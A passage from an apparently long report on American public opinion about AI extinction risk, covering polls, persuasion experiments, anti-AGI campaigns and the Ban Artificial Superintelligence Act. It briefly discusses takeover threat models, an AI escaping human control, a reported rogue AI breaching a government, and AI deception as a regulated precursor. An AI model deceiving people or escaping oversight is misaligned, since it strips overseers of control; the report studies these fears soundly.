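| AI's capability to cause them | February 2024 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
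| AI's capability to cause them | June 2024 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | May 2024 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | June 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

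The p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted here for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from what the objection predicts. The exception, in May, has a p-value slightly above 0.05, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi asked more people the same question in June. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

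This is good evidence that reading a few frightening headlines doesn't make people stop caring about everyday harms. But people can give every harm a high score on a rating scale, while a newspaper editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes is similarly careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussing long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

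There is less evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds this objection largely unsupported. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and attention to present harms has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. But present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. Critics would need to identify something that lost money or parliamentary time as a result of such talk.

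### From belief to action

People can come to think a danger is greater and still do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to find out what would make them act. It surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, asking which messages about AI would make them most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting their representative.

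They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating every message highly, and it scores each message by how often people prefer it to the others. A score of zero means people chose a message as most compelling and as least compelling about equally often.

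Arguments about jobs ranked first, those about children also did very well, and those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. People tended to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The scores are relative, so they don't measure how many people any message would persuade. A theme that came last out of six could still persuade many people to sign a petition. Each theme also had only three messages, so one could shift its average considerably. An odd line about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt reality lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been zero. Different wording might also have raised the score for existential risk, though Trippenbach and colleagues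 found that theme generally mattered more than style.

Choosing a message in a survey is also different from acting on it. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected them to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that won the test might therefore be rather poor at getting people to write to Congress.

Trippenbach and two of his co-authors work for organisations that want the public to demand rules on AI, and the paper is partly a campaign plan. They take the risk of extinction very seriously and hope that anger about jobs and children will produce audits, safety tests and liability laws that also guard against catastrophe. Their aims give them a reason to want the right answer, but also an interest in showing that campaigns like theirs are needed.

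### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages might fail. They admit that these reasons come from research on other subjects and that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to their existing worldview and minimise or reject the message. The researchers expect a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to catch people's attention and then put them off.

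If people reject such messages after hearing them, their estimates of the danger should stay the same or fall. The extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments raised them, and at Harvard none of those who knew only a little about the subject lowered their estimate after an hour on the book that Trippenbach and colleagues had in mind. But the people in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were paid to read, and those at Harvard had chosen to come. Someone who finds the subject unbearable may scroll past the headline or stay at home, and none of these experiments would measure this avoidance.

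The second barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. An ability that doubles every four months is 512 times as great after three years. A person who expects it to keep growing by the same amount as in the first four months would guess ten times. This error could make a warning about fast-improving AI sound unrealistic. But it affects how soon people expect the danger more than whether they believe in it, since someone can fear superintelligence without expecting it this decade.

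The third is that people engage most easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues contrast this with *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, whose viewers had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima and in many cases remembered the Second World War. The researchers also note that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, while news about the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots led to large jumps in searches for "AI suicide".

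A newer experiment tests part of this idea on other topics. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life in a future where a policy risk has come true. The stories were about either science funding or satellite cybersecurity. Compared with an ordinary short scenario, the personal stories made both risks feel closer, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations.

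Their effect on policy attitudes varied much more, at 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and 0.16 for science funding. The effect for science funding was only 0.10 when the comparison was with people who wrote about something unrelated, which is too small to distinguish from chance. So it seems possible to make even a remote danger feel personal, but people who feel closer to a danger don't always change their minds about policy. Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't test stories about extinction, which have the added difficulty that the main character dies.

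### Whether the polls of autumn 2026 change the picture

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote before the break-in at Hugging Face and the alarming news that followed. They saw no strong evidence that concern about extinction was growing. That no longer holds, at least for liberals, who have grown more concerned in YouGov's surveys. They also suggested that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the subject, which looks too strong now that about a third of Americans give firmly worried answers about AI and human survival.

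Their ranking of themes has held up better. In the ABC poll, about twice as many people saw a high risk of job losses as saw a high risk of extinction, although ABC asked how great each risk was, not which would move people to act. A politician choosing between the two subjects would probably still pick jobs. To find out whether the summer's events made extinction a better campaign message, someone would have to repeat the October 2025 test with the same 18 messages.

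The break-in may also have weakened the third barrier, because people can now relate the idea of losing control to something that happened to a real company. Engagious was rewriting its test messages when the full extent of the incident became known. Its first round had already found that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is typical, campaigners may not need to make people fear extinction to win their support for regulation, and many of the people they do frighten may already have supported it.

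## From fear to support for slowing, pausing or banning

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down, but far fewer want them to stop. Some people only want safety rules, which companies could follow while continuing their work. Others want a slowdown, a pause that ends when some condition is met, or a permanent ban. Someone who wants a ban will usually accept the milder measures too, so a poll that makes people pick one measure can understate support for the others.

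### Support for each measure

Safety rules are the most popular. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 per cent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. In the ABC poll that October, two-thirds thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 80 per cent of Democrats, 66 per cent of independents and 54 per cent of Republicans.

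Quinnipiac also gave people four options for what US AI companies should do. Thirty per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 per cent chose to slow down, so 77 per cent wanted at least a slowdown. The other 23 per cent chose one of the remaining options or had no opinion.

Reuters and Ipsos asked more simply whether slowing AI development would be good or bad. The Straits Times reports that 55 per cent said good and 13 per cent said bad. The remaining 32 per cent were unsure or didn't answer.

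In Politico's poll, according to The Blaze, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31 per cent wanted it to continue and 22 per cent didn't know. Support for a pause was much higher than in Quinnipiac's poll, probably because people who wanted a slowdown had to choose between pausing and continuing. Harris's voters preferred a pause by 58 per cent to 28, and Trump's voters by 44 per cent to 40.

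The clearest figure on support for a permanent ban comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute. Thirty per cent said that "superhuman AI" should never be developed.

| Measure | Poll and question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Quinnipiac: independent standards, even if they slow development | 86% | 9% |
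| Slowdown | Reuters/Ipsos: would it be good or bad? | 55% | 13% |
| Conditional pause | Politico: pause or continue? | 48% | 31% |
| Conditional pause | Quinnipiac: stop until safety can be evaluated (one of four options) | 30% | – |
| Permanent ban | Future of Life Institute: never develop superhuman AI (one of several options) | 30% | – |

The last row is about a machine that doesn't exist yet, while the others are about AI in general or today's companies. People may find it easier to forbid something they have never used. When CBS News asked about AI as a whole, most people preferred to slow it down, and very few wanted to stop it completely.

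### Opinion about the pace of AI

The public already wanted slower AI progress before the alarming events of summer 2026. In early June, YouGov found that 65 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 22 per cent thought the pace was about right and 1 per cent thought it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a poll that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC published in October, after the break-in at Hugging Face. In that poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, almost the same share as in June, while 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow.

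Democrats' and Republicans' views may have diverged, though. In June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought so, according to the Los Angeles Times. The two pollsters used different methods and wording, which could explain some of the wider gap. But Trump had also argued against a slowdown throughout September, which may have influenced his supporters.

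Earlier polls found even larger majorities for caution. In August 2023, 72 per cent of Americans wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In 2025, The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reported that 77 per cent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23 per cent preferred to move fast despite possible mistakes. That December, 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development to manage the risks and 2 in 10 favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

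The two polls from 2025 made caution sound attractive. Few people would choose making mistakes over getting something right, and "careful" is a positive word. The results are good evidence that not many people want speed for its own sake, but poor evidence of what they would give up to slow down. Quinnipiac's phrase "even if it slows down AI development" at least includes a drawback, but slower development isn't much of a drawback to the 77 per cent who wanted to slow down or stop.

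Some poll questions also combine guardrails with slowing down. Tim Malloy, a Quinnipiac analyst, described one choice as between a candidate who wants guardrails and to "slow it down a bit" and one who is "more go, go, go". About 7 in 10 preferred the first, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). A voter who wanted guardrails without a slowdown would have had to choose whichever candidate seemed closer to that view.

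### How the alternative changes support for a ban

The best evidence on wording comes from a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, which AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes. The institute advocates a more cautious approach to AI and ran the poll itself, using online panels of volunteers. It made people choose between two policies at a time:

| Choice | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
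|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Support for a ban was 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation, but 21 per cent when the alternative was mandatory standards, which 66 per cent chose. If everyone answered both questions, at least 29 per cent of voters must have chosen the ban in the first and standards in the second. The institute concludes that people were mostly refusing to leave AI unregulated, not calling for prohibition. That seems right, and support for banning local data centres followed a similar pattern, falling from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative came with safety rules.

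But the standards in this question were very appealing, because they would include guardrails to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI from evading human control. Someone who believes such guardrails would work has little reason to want a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares want one because they think nobody knows how to build guardrails that would work against a superintelligence. The question was worded as if such guardrails were possible, so the answers can't show what voters would choose if they doubted that.

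The word "ban" may also have put people off. The policy would have barred systems more powerful than today's only until research proved them safe, so it was a conditional pause. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. At least 48 per cent must have both agreed with this and preferred standards to the ban. Those views can be consistent, because a system can be more powerful than today's and still be less intelligent than people. But people also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they aren't given an alternative, so firm support is probably lower than 82 per cent.

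People may also think that something should never be built but not want the government to ban it. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked American adults in May 2024 about AI that could have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Forty-one per cent agreed that developers should never choose to build it, and 31 per cent disagreed. Thirty-one per cent supported a government ban, and 41 per cent opposed one. Each person saw a random half of the statements, so the two results come from overlapping groups of about 400 people, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. If people think about superintelligence in the same way, the 30 per cent who say it should never be developed may include some who would vote against a law to prevent it.

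### Polls that ask about superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, published its survey three days before the Statement on Superintelligence. The institute used "superhuman AI" to mean much the same as superintelligence, and gave examples such as strategic planning and designing better AI. It told respondents that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks, which is fairly balanced. It also told them that many AI researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks.

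Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent of respondents wanted companies either never to build superhuman AI or to wait for proof that people could control it safely. Since 30 per cent said never, about 34 per cent would allow it with that proof. Another 16 per cent would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, including only 5 per cent who chose "as quickly as possible".

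Max Tegmark, the institute's president, turned that last figure into the claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which Hardin quotes. That 95 per cent includes about 11 per cent who were happy for companies to develop superintelligence in the normal way, as well as people with mixed or no opinions. The institute's 64 per cent is a much better summary of its own survey.

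Some of the survey's answers are hard to interpret. Seventy-three per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, so at least 37 per cent supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development later, or approved of anything that sounded cautious. Sixty-six per cent called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but 23 per cent called it a bad reason. Some of them may have meant that extinction would be bad.

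Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked about the subject again at the end of September 2026, defining superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building it, and 61 per cent thought people would keep little or no control over it. The questions were different from those behind the 64 per cent of a year earlier, so the figures don't show a fall in opposition. A voter could oppose companies building superintelligence now and still accept it in 20 years or from a government laboratory.

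### Whether fearful people want restrictions

Many people worry about AI and human survival but don't want to stop AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned and 30 per cent wanted to stop powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, so at least 43 per cent of adults were concerned but didn't choose to stop them. Others want a pause without being very afraid. In Politico's poll, 37 per cent thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity or posed a significant risk of it, but 48 per cent wanted a pause. At least 11 per cent of adults therefore wanted a pause but saw at most a moderate risk or had no view.

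To find out how closely fear and policy go together, researchers need to compare each person's answers. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, did this with a survey of 1,099 American adults from the summer of 2023. People rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers averaged the ratings into three scores:

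- **Support for slowing AI** came from statements supporting public campaigns to slow it, supporting government regulation that slows it, and opposing such regulation (with the last score reversed).
- **Support for banning advanced AI** came from statements supporting a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems, and a global ban on developing sentience in AI.
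- **Perceived risk** came from statements that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations.

Support averaged 4.8 for slowing and 4.7 for banning, so a ban was almost as popular as a slowdown. The results are very different in polls where people have to choose between options, probably because here they rated each statement separately.

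Bullock and colleagues then estimated how strongly each score was associated with the others after adjusting for age, sex, income, politics and other factors. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. For example, people who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored, on average, 0.59 standard deviations higher on support for bans.

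| | Support for slowing | Support for banning |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (could easily be chance) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |

On the original scale, someone who scored 1.6 points higher on perceived risk tended to score about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing and about 1 point higher on support for banning. These are strong associations for an opinion survey, but all the factors together left more than half of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

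However, only one of the four statements used to measure perceived risk mentioned extinction, and people agreed with that one least, at 3.9 on average. Someone who worried about fraud and job losses could have scored quite high without fearing extinction. The study is good evidence that people who think AI is dangerous tend to want restrictions, but it doesn't isolate the fear of a superintelligence.

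Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which may also have strengthened the association. The statement supporting regulation that slows AI averaged 4.9, so consistent answers would have averaged 3.1 on the statement opposing it, but the actual average was 3.4. Unlike the risk and banning scores, the slowing score includes a reversed statement, which partly corrects for this tendency. The tendency could therefore help explain why risk seemed to predict support for bans better than support for slowing.

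Bullock and colleagues found that trust in government was associated with more support for restrictions, but only after they separated its effect from that of trust in AI companies. Before any adjustment, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for either policy. People who trusted government also tended to trust AI companies, and trust in companies was associated with less support for slowing.

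The measure of trust also included two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Without those two questions, the association between trust and support for slowing fell from 0.16 to 0.08. People may therefore be more willing to support a rule when they think the government could enforce it, whether or not they trust the government in general.

### What causes what

Fear could make people want restrictions, but the same correlation would appear if wanting restrictions made people more afraid. An illustrator who wants to ban AI because it copies her work may become more willing to believe it could also kill everyone. Or a third factor could cause both. People who dislike big technology companies might expect the worst of their products and also want the government to control them. Bullock and colleagues adjusted for some such factors, including trust in AI companies,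 but no survey can measure all of them. They say they couldn't test cause and effect with their data.

A randomised experiment that asked people about both the danger and the policies could better test whether fear increases support for slowing, pausing or banning AGI. If people who read an argument about extinction were more afraid and more supportive of a ban than a control group, the argument probably caused both differences. Even then, it might have increased support for a ban by making people distrust AI companies rather than by making them afraid.

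A single message would probably raise support for bans only slightly, though years of alarming news might do more. The extinction headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If this is equivalent to the same proportion of Bullock and colleagues' risk scale, and the whole association between perceived risk and support for bans is causal, the headlines would raise support by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale.

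### Why people who fear extinction reject a halt

In the CBS poll, people gave two main reasons for not wanting to stop AI. Most thought the United States had to develop AI to be competitive and do so faster than China, and they hoped for medical and scientific breakthroughs. CBS was describing Americans in general, so people who fear extinction may weigh these reasons differently.

The strength of the China argument depends on what people have to choose between. In the Associated Press poll, just under half rated competing with China as highly important, compared with about 8 in 10 for keeping AI under human control. Reuters and Ipsos found that 73 per cent thought safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23 per cent thought the opposite. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported that in 2024, 75 per cent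 of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over being the first country with extremely powerful AI.

These answers are consistent if people want to beat China, but not regardless of the consequences. A country that is ahead can slow down a little without losing its lead, but it will eventually lose it if it stops. Quinnipiac asked only what companies in the United States should do, so people who chose to stop may have accepted that China would carry on. A halt in both countries might get more support. Not everyone finds the China argument convincing, though. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who took part in the Associated Press poll, couldn't see why the United States had to do something just because China was doing it.

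Medical hopes are a better reason to continue with AI in general than to build superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83 per cent called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches skilled human experts. Only 58 per cent said the same of ending disease, ageing and death with superhuman AI. Someone could therefore support AI that designs drugs but oppose superintelligence, as long as they think the first won't quickly lead to the second.

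People might also doubt that a ban would work. In the same survey, 67 per cent expected companies to develop superhuman AI, and only 23 per cent expected something to prevent it. At least 31 per cent must therefore have both opposed developing it under present conditions and expected it to happen. Among those who knew more about what AI can already do, 77 per cent expected superhuman AI, compared with 54 per cent of those who knew least. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up *The Terminator*, told the Associated Press that he had no way to control AI and that "it's going to evolve". Someone who feels this way may not bother to support a ban, even if they are very frightened.

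### One person who holds all these views

A nurse whose husband has Parkinson's disease might be frightened because she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence will kill everyone if companies carry on as they are. She might think that strict safety rules and a slower pace would reduce the chance to 6 per cent, but that it would rise to 11 per cent if the United States alone stopped, because a less careful foreign laboratory would build superintelligence first.

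She agrees that a worldwide halt would be safest and would cut the chance to 1 per cent. But she gives it only a 1 in 10 chance of happening and lasting. If campaigning for a halt meant giving up on rules, and failure left things as they are, the overall chance of extinction would be

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%.

Rules are clearly better on her numbers, and they would also let research into her husband's disease continue. Her views are consistent, and new evidence could change them. A worldwide halt would become the safer choice if she came to think it had more than a 44 per cent chance of working. She might also change her mind if someone persuaded her that campaigning for a halt would make strict rules more likely.

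The same person could tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned about human survival and that AI companies should slow down, tell Reuters that a slowdown is good, and tell Bryson Gillette that she opposes companies building superintelligence. If Politico then asked her whether to pause AI or continue, she might reluctantly say continue because of China. Campaigners and AI companies could therefore both claim her support, since she would be among the 58 per cent who oppose superintelligence and the 31 per cent who want development to go on.

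## Who organises against AGI, and for what reasons

Two groups campaign against AI. One group thinks AI could kill everyone or escape human control, and wants to stop companies from building AGI or superintelligence. The other group is much larger and objects to what AI companies are already doing, such as replacing workers, harming children and using up electricity and water. Its members have had most of their success by voting against data centres. A few politicians, above all Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, try to speak for both groups.

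### Campaigns about extinction and loss of control

| Campaign | Who took part | Demand | What followed | Dangers it stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Over 1,000 signers at first, later more than 30,000 | Stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No leading laboratory paused | Loss of control, propaganda, lost jobs |
| PauseAI, since 2023 | Volunteers in several countries, with protests often of a few dozen people | A treaty to pause the most powerful systems until they are safe | No treaty | Extinction, misuse, lost jobs |
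| Stop AI, since 2024 | A small group around San Francisco | A permanent ban on AGI | Police arrested members for blocking OpenAI's doors | Extinction |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | A handful of people outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Stop, or promise to stop if rivals do | No promise at the time | Extinction and other catastrophes |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | More than 100,000 signers | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | No prohibition | Lost jobs, freedom and control, extinction |
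| Pro-Human Assembly, 15 September 2026 | Politicians, experts and industry insiders in Washington | Much stronger government control of AI | Sanders introduced his bill eight days later | Corporate power |

None of these campaigns emphasises the idea that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people. The pause letter asks whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace them, but doesn't explain why such minds would do so. The Statement on Superintelligence mentions extinction at the end of a list that starts with people becoming economically obsolete.

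This vagueness helps a campaign because someone who fears that a dictator will use superintelligence to rule the world can sign next to someone who fears Bostrom's paper-clip machine, as long as the text doesn't say which of them is right. The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* lists the businessman Richard Branson, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signers of the 2025 statement. They would probably disagree about the details of the disaster.

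The indifference argument appears instead in the books and proposals behind the campaigns. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bases its draft treaty on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The paper argues that the treaty would work technically if countries adopted it now, but acknowledges that they lack the political will to do so.

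The campaigns have achieved very little directly. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Musk as saying in December, while he was still running xAI, that he had "a lot of AI nightmares" and would slow AI down if he could.

The hunger strikers outside Google DeepMind may have done slightly better. One of them wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, to say that he would stop if the other developers did. The following January, according to the same announcement, Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. That is close to what the striker asked for, although it commits him to nothing until everyone else agrees, and there is no evidence that the strike changed his mind.

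PauseAI and Stop AI differ in both their demands and their methods. PauseAI organises lawful protests, while Stop AI's members are willing to break the law by sitting in front of doors. A pause at the current level of ability is much easier to define than a ban on superintelligence, because officials can compare a new system with existing ones, whereas a ban has to describe in advance a system that nobody has seen.

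### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, tried to write such a description in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced the bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day.

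The definition of superintelligence changed between the two dates. The table compares *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, with the sponsors' later press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, and with The Standard's description of the bill.

| Version | An AI counts as superintelligent if it can… | …or if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
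| Press release, 23 September | Exceed people "across most domains" | Destroy or disempower humanity |
| Bill, as The Standard describes it | Surpass people across most fields | Take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity |

The earlier wording would have banned AGI as well, and might have covered systems already on sale, because a chatbot that drafts contracts, translates poetry and writes code about as well as a professional arguably matches people across a broad range of tasks. The earlier wording also covered any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level.

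The later wording leaves slightly more room for AGI. A system that equals people at everything would be legal under the first test until it got slightly better at most things. The wording also doesn't specify which people an AI has to exceed. An AI might easily outperform an average adult in medicine, law and chemistry but still do worse than a good specialist in each. If the comparison is with average adults, the ban could apply quite soon.

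The second test depends on what an AI could do, whatever its goals, so it would cover an indifferent machine, a hateful one and an obedient one controlled by a tyrant. That makes sense for a law, because inspectors can't reliably determine an AI's goals. But without letting an AI try to overthrow a government, they would still struggle to check whether it could.

The bill's critics focus on the difficulty of setting a threshold. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers have long outdone people at particular tasks, so regulators would have to decide when improvements across many tasks had gone too far. One response is to ban the steps that lead to superintelligence. *Article II* of the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, does this by presuming that anyone who exceeds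 the treaty's limits on AI development without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

A similar provision in the American bill would restrict "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify its own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

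Deception is an easy standard to meet on that list, because many chatbots can already tell a convincing lie if someone asks them to play a spy. Unless the department interpreted "deception" narrowly, it could restrict a lot of software that has nothing to do with superintelligence.

### The pause and the penalties

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, but its temporary pause on "advanced" AI would affect companies much sooner. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the new department could change every year. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. The leading companies passed it years ago, and outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice that number.

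The Standard explains that during the pause, companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy ones they hadn't yet released. A hospital could presumably keep using a chatbot it already had, but nobody could adapt the underlying model to read the hospital's scans. Casar told Roll Call that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. His description is accurate for small specialised systems but less accurate for new uses of the big general ones.

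The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had written its safety rules. A president who disliked the law couldn't weaken it by leaving the department unstaffed, because that would prolong the pause.

After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, altered or disabled. It would also work with the State Department on an international ban.

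People who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from working in the industry for ten years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which, according to MeriTalk, would force them to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

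Several people who work on AI endorsed Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thought the most likely result of the current path was an existential catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes both. Neither position requires believing that catastrophe is certain, and Cerón Uribe's statement doesn't imply that it is more likely than a good outcome.

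The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the bill as soon as the sponsors announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, so banning advances in it would be a "profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). This objection is stronger against the pause than against the permanent ban, because systems well short of superintelligence could provide many of those benefits.

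Even some people who fear superintelligence didn't support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was needed. He had earlier called for a deal between the United States and China that each could check and enforce. People in the tech industry have similarly told Casar that they object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders thinks such an agreement is possible, and compares it to the nuclear treaty Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev.

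### What Sanders and Casar are afraid of

The sponsors cite almost every danger people associate with AI. Casar said superintelligence could kill countless people if "the wrong humans" or "rogue AI" wielded it, which covers both misuse and loss of control. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders listed jobs, privacy, children's wellbeing and democracy, then said he worried even more about the future of the human race. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that his evidence included a rise in cyberattacks by people using AI and what he called the first known case of a rogue AI breaching a government.

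Sanders sometimes makes the machine itself sound hostile. He quoted Bengio as saying that nobody knows how to make sure machines "won't turn against us", and his earlier bill on data centres quotes Musk's remark that AI is like "summoning the demon". In his Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders wrote more neutrally that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet, but he didn't say whether it would dislike them.

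Sanders's most developed argument is about the people who own the machines. In an October column for The Atlantic, which the Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV summarised in *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), he accused Silicon Valley's richest men of being willing to hand the planet to machines. He cited Sam Altman's 2017 prediction that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants, and a recent post in which Elon Musk compared humanity to the small program that starts a computer. Sanders took this to mean that Musk sees people as only a step towards digital superintelligence.

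Sanders argues that the builders don't care enough whether humanity survives. In Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's version, the machine is indifferent to what happens to anyone, and its builders may be kind people who make a technical mistake. Sanders's argument is easier to turn into a political campaign, since voters can do something about a billionaire, but it is a weaker argument for a permanent ban. If the owners' attitudes were the main problem, a public laboratory with better people in charge might solve it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence built there would kill everyone too.

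### What happened to the bill

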